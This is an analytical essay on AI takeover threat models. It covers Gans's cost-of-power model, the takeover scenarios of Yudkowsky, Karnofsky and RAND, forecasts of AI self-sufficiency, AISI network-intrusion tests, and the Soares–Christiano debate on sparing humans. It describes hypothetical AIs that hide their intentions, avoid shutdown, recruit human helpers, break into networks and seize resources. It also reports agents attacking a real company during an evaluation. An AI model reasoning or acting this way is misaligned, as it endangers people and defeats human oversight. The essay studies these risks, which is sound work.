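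Thorstad's objections are mostly about whether an AI would have dangerous goals. They are much less reassuring about an AI that already gives human welfare no weight, because whether it attacks depends only on what it would gain or lose.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find a more general result. He notes that the region model relies on specific assumptions about how regions change and how resources grow. In his framework, an AI with randomly chosen goals moves through a tree of decisions and chance events. An option gives the AI more power if it lets the AI bring about a wider range of probabilities over the possible outcomes. Tarsney proves that such an AI is more likely than not to choose an option that keeps everything the alternative offers and adds something new. If the option widens the range in every direction, the AI is almost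 certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so we often cannot say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what AIs with unknown goals would choose. His results are more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that has a good chance of near-absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. Even then, he makes an exception for an AI that already has very good prospects without seizing power, or that would have to sacrifice a lot to seize it. The dispute over whether an AI would lose too much from conflict concerns these exceptions. Tarsney is especially interested in how often an AI would seek power despite large sacrifices and a limited chance of success, but leaves this to future research.

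### A price for power

Gans includes the cost of power directly in his model. He starts from the "jungle economy" that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007, which is based on force instead of exchange. Each person has a certain strength and can take the resources of anyone weaker. Using strength costs nothing, and people cannot form coalitions. Gans adds an AI, which takes everything if it is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources.

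He then asks how the AI would become so strong. A newly activated paperclip-making AI might know how to make paperclips but have no special ability to take things from people. Gans therefore starts it at strength 0 and places humans on a scale from 0 (the weakest) to 1 (the strongest). Raising its strength to y costs the AI c(y), and each further increase costs at least as much as the last. An AI of strength y can take everything held by humans weaker than y. If f(s) is the amount held by humans of strength s, the AI chooses y to maximise

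∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The first term is everything the AI takes, and the second is what it spends on getting strong enough to take it. The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person's resources are worth more than what it would spend on the extra strength needed to seize them.

Gans's Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to take everything. The first is that, at every point on the scale, the next person's resources are worth more than the additional strength costs. The second is that the cost of each additional step rises at least as fast as people's holdings do, but robbing the strongest person is still worthwhile. The AI's profit per step then never rises as it moves up the scale, so if the last step is profitable, all the earlier ones were too.

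For example, suppose humans hold one unit of resources in total, spread evenly, so that f is 1 everywhere. Let the cost of strength be c(y) = ky²/2, where a higher k raises the cost. The marginal cost of strength is then ky and the marginal gain is 1, so the AI stops when y reaches 1/k, or takes everything if k is 1 or less.

| Cost of power (k) | Share of resources taken | Spent on power | Left for the AI's goal |
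|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 5% |

When k is 2, the AI stops at half of all resources, having taken everything from the weaker half of humanity and nothing from the stronger half. When k is 0.5, the AI robs everyone. It also does so when k is 1, even though conquering everyone then uses up half of the world's resources. Conflict can thus use up an enormous amount of resources without deterring the AI.

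In this example, raising the cost of strength reduces the number of victims but never brings it to zero, because the first small increase in strength costs almost nothing. For the AI to rob nobody, that first increase must cost more than the weakest people own. For instance, the AI would rob nobody if each unit of strength cost 1.2 from the start.

The distribution of resources also matters. Suppose stronger people own more, with f(s) = 2s, while the total remains 1. The AI's net gain from robbing everyone up to strength y is then y²(1 − k/2), so it takes everything if k is below 2 and nothing if k is above 2. The weak own so little that the AI attacks them only if it can profitably go on to rob the strong. At a k of 1.5, the AI would take everything under this unequal distribution but only two thirds under the equal one.

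### Paying for each step

An AI that starts with nothing cannot acquire all its strength at once. Gans therefore adds the condition that the resources the AI has already taken must be enough to reach the next level of strength. The AI uses what it takes from the weakest people to become strong enough to rob slightly stronger people, and so on. To begin, it must be able to rob the weakest person without using any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine an AI getting its first resources by persuading people or trading services with them.

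This condition can stop an AI from starting a conquest that would be very profitable overall. Suppose that in the equal world the AI must first spend 0.1 on equipment, and that further strength costs y²/4. Conquering everyone would cost 0.35 and bring in 1, but the AI has nothing to buy the equipment with. If it could get a little more than 0.1 as a gift, earnings or a loan, it could go on to take everything. The protection is weak if people routinely give AIs money, computers and factories to manage. Gans suggests that controlling access to resources is a key to limiting the harm AI could do, and relates this to proposals to bar AIs from owning property.

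The ban on coalitions makes conquest much easier in this model than it would be in reality, where people have police forces, armies and alliances. The AI only needs to be stronger than the strongest single person, because nobody helps the people it robs. Suppose instead that humans could unite, that the AI would then need a strength of 3 to beat them, and that the same cost formula held at that level. At a k of 0.5, winning would cost 2.25, more than twice what all humans own, so the AI would not attack. If humans remained divided, it would take everything. At a k of 0.1, it could beat the united humans for 0.45, but it would need to have that much at the start, because it could not build up resources by robbing isolated weak people first. At a k of 0.001, the cost would be 0.0045, and uniting would do little to protect anyone.

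The model leaves out several other costs. Humans do not spend more on defence when the AI arms itself, as they would in the contest models. A strong enough AI is certain to win and destroys nothing by fighting. People's resources are a fixed stock, so the AI loses no future production by robbing them, and it never considers whether it would gain more by leaving them enough to keep working. Thompson's model of a predatory superintelligence includes that choice.

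All these omissions make attacking look more attractive than it should. But the AI's behaviour depends mainly on k, and Gans does not estimate k or say how it would change as AI improves. If greater intelligence makes power easier to acquire, as seems likely, a superintelligence would be at the top of the table.

### Would an AI switch on a stronger AI?

Gans goes on to argue that an AI might refuse to acquire power even when Proposition 2 tells it that power would be profitable. He makes two assumptions:

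- A1: An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- A2: Gaining more power requires abilities specifically for accumulating power.

A paperclip-making AI that wanted power would therefore have to build a separate AI whose goal was to accumulate it. This specialist would become stronger than its maker, take its maker's resources, and use them to accumulate still more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would be unable to control it, just as humans worry that they could not control an AI more powerful than themselves. Since some paperclips are better than none, the paperclip AI leaves the specialist switched off. Gans calls this result Proposition 3.

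The paperclip AI would still be willing to build specialist research AIs, such as one that worked out how to make paperclips from wood, because they would have no power to take its resources. A research AI would not build a power-accumulating AI either, because it would face the same danger. Gans concludes that such AIs would remain unable to take anything by force and would have to get resources through voluntary trade. He adds that a paperclip AI therefore could not make humans worse off, but this goes too far, because an AI that bought enormous quantities of zinc would raise the price for everyone else who needed it, even if every seller was happy with the deal.

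Gans described the argument as preliminary when he announced the first version of the paper in a Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017). The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2026, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's record of the working paper. The argument depends heavily on A1, and Gans discusses two ways an AI might escape it.

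An AI might be better than humans at controlling its helpers. It could perhaps give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it took. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain that its work was finished. If it saw any chance that it would need more power, it would keep accumulating power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but Gans does not show that a superintelligence could not solve a problem that humans have so far failed to solve. He says it is not easy to dismiss the possibility that an AI would have some advantage in controlling other AIs.

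An AI might instead improve itself without creating a separate agent, and keep its original goal. Gans says his paper cannot determine whether this is possible. If it is, Proposition 3 no longer applies, and the AI again takes everything under the conditions of Proposition 2.

Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed the argument in a thread called *AI and the paperclip problem*. One commenter argued that an AI could copy the code that describes its goal into its successor, which would be much easier than turning human values into code. Another replied that this code might not be in a separate module that could be removed and reused. An AI could also run complete copies of itself. If it wanted paperclips to exist regardless of who made them, the copies would share its goal, and the conflict of interests that Gans's argument requires would not arise. The copies would be no more intelligent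 than the original, but many of them could do a great deal of work on acquiring power.

The same commenter argued that a paperclip AI would take the gamble even if it would probably lose control. Suppose it could safely make a billion paperclips in a factory, or build a specialist that had a one-in-a-billion chance of remaining loyal and producing 10²⁰ paperclips. The gamble would yield 10¹¹ paperclips on average, a hundred times as many as the factory. Gans avoids this calculation by assuming that the specialist is certain to take everything. The commenter's argument works only if the AI values the last paperclip as much as the first. An AI that valued each additional paperclip less than the one before might prefer the factory.

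An AI that expected humans to shut it down, or a rival AI to seize its resources, would also have less to lose by building a specialist it might not control, since it could not count on keeping the factory anyway. Gans's argument is therefore least reassuring when AIs already expect such threats.

Proposition 3 offers no protection if a person builds an AI whose goal is to gain power, because that AI can start gaining power without creating a dangerous successor. Gans acknowledges this in his VoxEU column *AI and the paperclip problem*, where he describes a human building such an AI as the greater risk.

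## What it would take to overpower humans by force

In Gans's model, how much an AI takes depends on the price of power, which he never estimates. Other writers have described how an AI might defeat humanity and what it would need. Most wanted to know whether an AI could win, so we have to infer the cost from their scenarios.

### The claim that killing would be cheap

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone on Earth within the same second by poisoning them. The AI in his scenario starts with little more than an internet connection. He offers this as a lower bound on the danger, since a superintelligence could presumably find a plan at least as good as any a human can think of.

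The scenario puts extreme values into the decision rule from the start of this report. The AI needs no army, so c is close to zero. Nobody has time to respond, so p is close to 1. The attack leaves mines, factories and power lines standing, so d is also low, provided the AI has no use for human work. Surprise accounts for much of why these values are so extreme, because people who don't know they are in a conflict will devote very few resources to it.

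Yudkowsky does not estimate the resources required, however. He argues that physics allows the necessary technology and that a mind far better than ours could develop it. Even if he is right, the AI might have to spend resources on experiments and failed attempts, and it would risk discovery while it worked. A pill that costs a few cents to manufacture may have cost a billion dollars to develop. An estimate of c should likewise include development, unless the AI would have done the research for other reasons.

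He also claims that the AI's technology would let it operate without any human infrastructure. This claim gets less attention than the poisoning, but it matters more to whether the AI would gain from attacking, because an AI that killed everyone easily would still be much worse off if it lost its electricity as a result.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside why AIs around the world would cooperate against humans, assumes that they do, and asks what would happen next.

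His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using figures based on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work. The developer could therefore use the computers that trained the AI to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Each copy could do any work a person can do remotely from a computer.

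That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, which might increase their number to billions. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power and nothing else changed, there would be about 30 million copies, still far more than the number of soldiers in any army.

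Karnofsky argues that humans might not unplug the servers in time, because the AIs would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or hide their activities on a company's own machines. They could then make money, build military equipment and break into computer systems until they were strong enough to fight. He also argues that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would not keep each other in check if they preferred to cooperate against humans. But he assumes that cooperation from the start. If half of the AIs fought for humanity, the attackers would lose most of their advantage.

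Karnofsky's attack is much more expensive than Yudkowsky's, because it requires factories, weapons and years of preparation. It also has an opportunity cost. Suppose that 300 million copies could each earn $100,000 a year. If 1% of them worked on the war for a year, the AIs would forgo $300 billion. That is only 1% of their income, but the gains from winning would still have to cover it. His essay is therefore an argument that p could be high, and it provides much less information about c.

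### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

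The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and reached a different verdict on each:

- Nuclear war: They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive it.
- Pathogens: They could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out.
- Climate: They judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if an AI accelerated it. Deliberate interference on a huge scale could do so. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but its authors found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

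Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, and the ability both to persuade humans to help it and to hide what it was doing. It would also need to keep running without human maintenance, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

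The RAND team did not estimate the resources any of this would take. "Very hard" describes the number and size of the obstacles, and a superintelligence might find some of them easy to overcome. Three scenarios also cannot cover everything such an AI might think of. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. The same objection makes Yudkowsky's claim hard to test. If a superintelligence can always use a method that humans haven't thought of, no study of known methods could show that killing everyone would take a lot of resources.

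### Defeat with few deaths

The Observatory's other complaint, that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, is more useful for estimating what a takeover would require. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that had taken control by similar means could kill the survivors later, by any method and at any speed it chose.

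The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. The bombing came after several days of fighting against a large invading army, and any estimate of what the conquest required should include that army. The Dutch also had reason to think most of them would survive an occupation. People who expected an AI to exterminate them would gain nothing by surrendering, and might go on fighting after far heavier losses. But an AI could conceal its intentions, and the Observatory is right that it might need to kill only a small fraction of humanity to win.

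Killing everyone would be much harder than killing almost everyone. As Vermeer points out, a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The survivors would be in the places hardest to reach, so each additional death would probably take more effort than the one before. Each would also gain the AI less, because once it controlled the world's mines and power stations, a village on a remote island would have little it could use. An AI interested only in resources might therefore stop well short of extinction, unless it judged the survivors to be a threat or its industry destroyed their environment.

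When we estimate what a conflict would take, we should therefore specify the outcome we mean. RAND's conclusion about extinction does not show that defeating humans would be difficult. Similarly, showing that an AI could kill billions of people with few resources would not show that the AI could survive the result.

### Replacing the people who keep the machines running

AI systems run on chips that wear out and need a constant supply of electricity. People operate the power stations, dig up the raw materials and repair the equipment in chip plants. If enough of them died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a RAND report quoted in The Sociable. Before an AI could safely kill these people, it would have to build machines that could do their jobs.

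Suppose everything humans own is worth 60 to an AI. Killing them would cost 1, and building an industry that could run without them would cost 100. If the AI had to build that industry to attack, it would net 60 − 1 − 100 = −41, so it would do better to leave humans alone. If it had already built the industry for other reasons, such as making goods more cheaply, the same attack would net 60 − 1 = 59.

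The cost of killing has hardly any effect on either answer. If killing were free, the results would be −40 and 60. The decision depends almost entirely on how much of the replacement industry already exists:

| Industry already built (out of 100) | Cost of building the rest | Result of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −41 |
| 41 | 59 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 29 |
| 100 | 0 | 59 |

The AI would break even when 41% of the industry was in place. If trade with humans were worth 30 to it, it would not attack until more than 71% was in place. Even then it could gain more by waiting, because humans might pay for the rest. An AI that feared a rival, or expected humans to shut it down, would have less reason to wait.

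Humans may well pay for most of what an AI would need to overpower them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update could put millions of robots bought for ordinary work under a hostile AI's control. If a company bought robots for its warehouse and an AI later took control of them, the AI would gain part of its workforce without paying for it.

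An AI could also avoid much of the expense by keeping some workers alive, although it would then have to feed and guard them. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the replacement industry costs very little because the AI's new technology takes the place of human industry altogether. His conclusion that an attack would be cheap therefore needs low values in place of both the 100 and the 1.

### How soon AI could manage without people

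Cotra, who now works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, calls AIs that meet this condition a "self-sufficient AI population". In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs would have to reach this point before they killed the last human, or they would destroy themselves too. But Cotra notes that they might be able to take over the world earlier, while still relying on people for some physical work.

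This definition requires the AI to have the robots it needs to run a power station, not just the ability to run one. Cotra expects the gap between ability and use to be short, because AI companies and chip manufacturers would rush to automate their own operations. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate why their estimates differ so much.

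Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their control software is not good enough, and AI software is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also a serious problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week is too expensive to replace a worker, however clever it is. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundred million or more reliable robots that would be needed. He mentions a company whose delivery robots already seemed to work well when he visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

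Chip plants raise a different difficulty, because much of the knowledge needed to run them isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge before then. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also work out what was missing by trial and error, though it might do the job badly at first.

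Lee also expects the last few per cent of human work to be the hardest to automate. A robot might do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, but someone would still have to be there for the other 1%, and the same would be true at thousands of other sites. Cotra guesses that the current population of AIs needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, but she would like someone to count them across the whole chain of production. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might manage with a small group of people it had threatened or won over.

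Lee's forecast implies that the replacement industry in the calculation above will remain expensive for decades. Cotra's implies that businesses may have paid for most of it by the mid-2030s. She also considers a faster route, in which superintelligent systems invent radically new technology and never need humanoid robots. Lee doubts this would be quick but doesn't rule it out.

### Breaking into computers

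Nearly every scenario requires the AI to break into computer networks. To measure this ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and tested whether AI models could take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from gathering information about the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

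In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation "The Last Ones", The Decoder reported. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

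Rob Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites an AISI paper that gives a cost of about $80 for Opus 4.6's best attempt. That attempt took around 10 hours, used 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so an attempt of the same length would cost about $400. Each success would then cost about $1,300 if 3 attempts in 10 succeed, or about $670 if 6 in 10 do.

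A human expert who charged $100 an hour for 20 hours would cost $2,000. On these rough figures, a dollar spent on the model achieves between 1.5 and 3 times as much as a dollar spent on the expert, far less than the million-to-one advantage we assumed in the contest model. The hourly rate is invented, though, and the comparison doesn't account for the scarcity of human experts or an AI's ability to run thousands of attempts at once. The models are also changing quickly. By June, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

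Defenders can buy the same models as attackers. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion from AISI's results that a defender must spend more tokens finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. This is a contest in the economists' sense. If both sides have equally good models, the technology itself doesn't give either side more for its money. A superintelligence that humans could not use for their own defence would be in a much stronger position.

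In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during an evaluation. A human intruder risks prison, but an agent scored only on its results loses nothing by breaking in unless someone builds a penalty into its task. Without that penalty, the agent gives up only the computing power it uses, so even a small advantage can make breaking in worthwhile. The agents did not need to be hostile to the company. The attack also does not show that they could have defeated a government. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

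The cyber results are a poor basis for estimating what it would cost to conquer the world. At $1,300 each, an AI could break into a million corporate networks for $1.3 billion, but only if every network resembled AISI's simulation and nobody reacted. After the first few thousand attacks, other companies would repair the same flaws or disconnect their machines. Some of the most important systems would also be much better protected than an ordinary company's.

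An AI that controlled every computer in the world would still have physical work to do. It could switch off a power station through its control system, but it would need someone on site to replace a damaged transformer. The people there could also threaten to wreck the station. An AI would need machines that could fight soldiers, a supply of fuel and spare parts, and a way to replace its losses to hold a port. AISI's tests involve none of these, so we cannot use them to estimate how many robots an AI would lose in taking the port or what it would cost to build more.

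## What it would cost to spare humans and guard against them

An AI that was certain of defeating humans would still have to decide whether to leave them alive. In 2023, Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* started an argument on LessWrong about how much an AI would give up by sparing them. The figures in that argument are guesses, as several of the people who offered them said, but we can check whether they agree with each other and with what physicists know about the Sun and the expansion of the universe.

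### Soares's reasons

Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to humans and can always use more resources. It might burn the living matter on Earth for fuel. He recalls that this matter holds about ten days' worth of sunlight, the same figure as in his earlier paper with Benson-Tilsen. With the extra energy, the AI could think faster or launch its space probes sooner, and so reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

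The AI might also surround the Sun with solar collectors or take it apart. Earth would then freeze, and everyone would die without the AI attacking anyone. Finally, Soares thinks humans alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but they could build another superintelligence that would be a real problem for the first.

The energy in the biosphere is a much weaker reason than the other two, except at the very beginning. At 10⁸ joules per square metre, all the living matter on land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, according to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), and would take 40 years to use this much energy at that rate. The Sun gives off the same amount in about 40 microseconds. An AI that relied on today's power stations might therefore want to burn the forests, but it would gain almost nothing by doing so once it had surrounded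 the Sun with solar collectors.

### Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares should say how many more resources an AI would get by killing humans. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth more. He thought the main disadvantage of sparing humans would be delay, because an AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He thought keeping Earth liveable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year.

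This delay would slightly reduce how much of the universe we could reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies keep moving out of reach of anything that leaves Earth, even at the speed of light. Ord calculates that each year of delay reduces the volume we could still affect by about one part in 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion. A month's delay would reduce it by one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy on average. The proportion is much the same for any spacecraft that travels faster than 2% of the speed of light.

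A loss of one billionth corresponds to a delay of five years, and a loss of one trillionth to about two days. Christiano's guess of a one-month delay falls between them, so his guesses are consistent with each other. But Ord's calculation only gives the loss from a one-month delay, and we have no comparable way to check whether the delay would be a month.

The calculation also relies on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the limits may not apply if that model is wrong. Stars burn fuel while the AI waits, but a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a month's delay wastes only about one part in 120 billion of its lifetime output.

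### How the cost changes as the AI grows

Sparing humans would take a tiny share of the reachable universe's resources, but a new AI doesn't control all of those resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone's body running. The table compares this with Ord's figures for the power available at different scales and shows what the AI would give up by leaving Earth all of its sunlight.

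| Power the AI controls | Share needed to run 8 billion human bodies | Share given up by leaving Earth its sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| What humanity controls now (1.2 × 10¹³ watts) | 7% | Thousands of times what the AI has |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth (2 × 10¹⁷ watts) | 4 parts in a million | 100% |
| The Sun (4 × 10²⁶ watts) | 2 parts in a quadrillion | 5 parts in 10 billion |
| The Milky Way (4 × 10³⁷ watts) | 2 parts in 10²⁶ | 5 parts in 10²¹ |

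If an AI that controlled the Sun left humans 0.01% of its resources, they would have far more energy than humans have ever used. If it controlled only what humanity controls now, 0.01% would be 1.2 billion watts, enough to run the bodies of 12 million people. Even the 7% in the table leaves out the energy used to grow food, heat houses and make medicines. People also need land. If everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would take up about 4% of the world's land. Farms now cover about a third of the world's land.

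A large sacrifice at the start can still be a tiny one in the long run. Suppose an AI's industry doubles in size every T years if the AI reinvests all of its output. If the AI instead sets aside a share s of its initial output for humans, and never increases the amount, it will eventually reach any given size later than it would have done by

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

If T is one year and s is 7%, the delay is about 38 days, which loses one part in 48 billion of the reachable universe. Setting aside half of the initial output for humans delays the AI by one year. Setting aside 90% delays it by 3.3 years, which loses one part in 1.5 billion and leaves the AI with more than 99.9999999% of what it could otherwise have had.

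The delay also shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. If industry doubled every month, setting aside 7% would delay the AI by only three days. Christiano similarly says that people who share the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, should expect a delay of hours or days, because they expect AI to advance extremely quickly. He finds those views implausible.

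### What the AI would be sparing

Christiano thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible cause of human deaths than a shell around the Sun. Heat alone could be enough. If AI industry on Earth started at 12 trillion watts and kept doubling, then after about 11 doublings it would give off a tenth as much energy, as heat, as Earth receives in sunlight. That would warm the planet by very roughly 10°C. To keep people alive, the AI would have to move its industry into space before then, slow its growth, or protect people from the heat.

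Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares some of these options in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, though the people might be living in shelters while the oceans boiled. In the comments, he suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then resume expanding.

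Preserving Earth would take longer. Greenblatt guesses that doing more of the growth in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. A three-year delay would lose the AI about one part in 1.7 billion of the reachable universe.

Greenblatt also considers scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, which he says might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. That figure seems too low, because a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days, which is very little time to find and scan 8 billion people. He says in the comments that rounding people up would cause a similar delay whether the AI scanned or sheltered them.

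The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will probably survive on a small share of resources if AI cares about it even slightly. In the discussion below the post, its author concedes that a stingy superintelligence could use even less by letting everyone die and later recreating humanity from genetic data and archives. The author counts this as preserving the future of humanity. Low estimates of the resources needed to spare humans are therefore reassuring only if we know whether they assume that the people now alive survive.

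Once the AI had spread to other stars, it could provide for humans with a tiny share of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans a whole star permanently would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all resources. This is consistent with Ord's estimate that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A month's delay at the start would lose the AI at least ten billion times as many resources as giving up the star.

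### Guarding the survivors

Soares is probably right that killing humans would be easier than watching them to make sure they didn't build a rival. But an AI might still watch them if surveillance took few enough resources. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion while devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security.

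A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argues that guarding each human with several superintelligent AI police officers would not take many resources compared with keeping that human fed. The officers could also help run the humans' habitat, so the AI would not be spending those resources only on guarding.

The comparison with food depends on how efficient the guards are. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If an AI guard needed the same, five guards would use 100 watts, as much as the person they were watching. If each guard needed 1,000 watts, which is more realistic for present-day hardware, five guards for every human would use 40 trillion watts. That is more than three times the power humanity controls today, but only a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Christiano's estimate therefore holds for an AI that controls the Sun, even if its guards are inefficient,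 but not for an AI that has only recently escaped human control.

The risk that remains despite the guards may matter more than the electricity they use. If an AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to a human-built rival, its expected loss would be a billionth of its resources, about 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay. Christiano says the chance would be much lower, and "serious trouble" need not mean losing everything. But the delay would be the main loss from sparing humans only if the risk of total defeat were below about one in 60 billion. Nobody has shown that guards could reduce the risk that far, particularly if the guards were AIs that humans might deceive or win over.

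*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that the AI's advantage is crucial. It argues that an AI with a strong enough advantage could keep humans safe and harmless using only a fraction of the resources it had set aside for them. The post sees extinction as a danger mainly in the transitional period, before AIs have an overwhelming lead.

### Why a tiny cost leads to opposite conclusions

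Yudkowsky's estimate of Earth's share of sunlight is correct. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 million metres. At Earth's distance, sunlight is spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 billion metres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He and Christiano agree that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources, but disagree about what an AI would do as a result.

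Let e be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humans, and let k be the largest share it would give up to keep them alive. The AI spares them if k is greater than e. If it is indifferent to them, k is zero, and it will not spare them however small e is. This is the case in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an AI that can put extra resources to use. But if e is one part in 60 billion, a k of one part in a billion is more than enough for the AI to spare humans.

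Yudkowsky stresses the first case. Bernard Arnault, with his $170 billion, could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky says that sentence depends almost entirely on "if he wanted to". Arnault could also pay for only about 2.2 billion such purchases, far fewer than the possible ways to spend $77. For the same reason, Yudkowsky finds no comfort in the size of the Solar System. An AI that wanted to keep humans alive could do so with a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, even if the Solar System were small.

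Christiano stresses the second case. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, because preferences form in messy ways. He also argues that if sparing humans takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against human survival will matter more than those resources. In his view, Soares's post leaves out the most important question.

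Soares replied that he had only meant to explain why an indifferent AI would kill people. The post says that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. In the comments, he accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build its own improved version of them, which he would not count as sparing us, just as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

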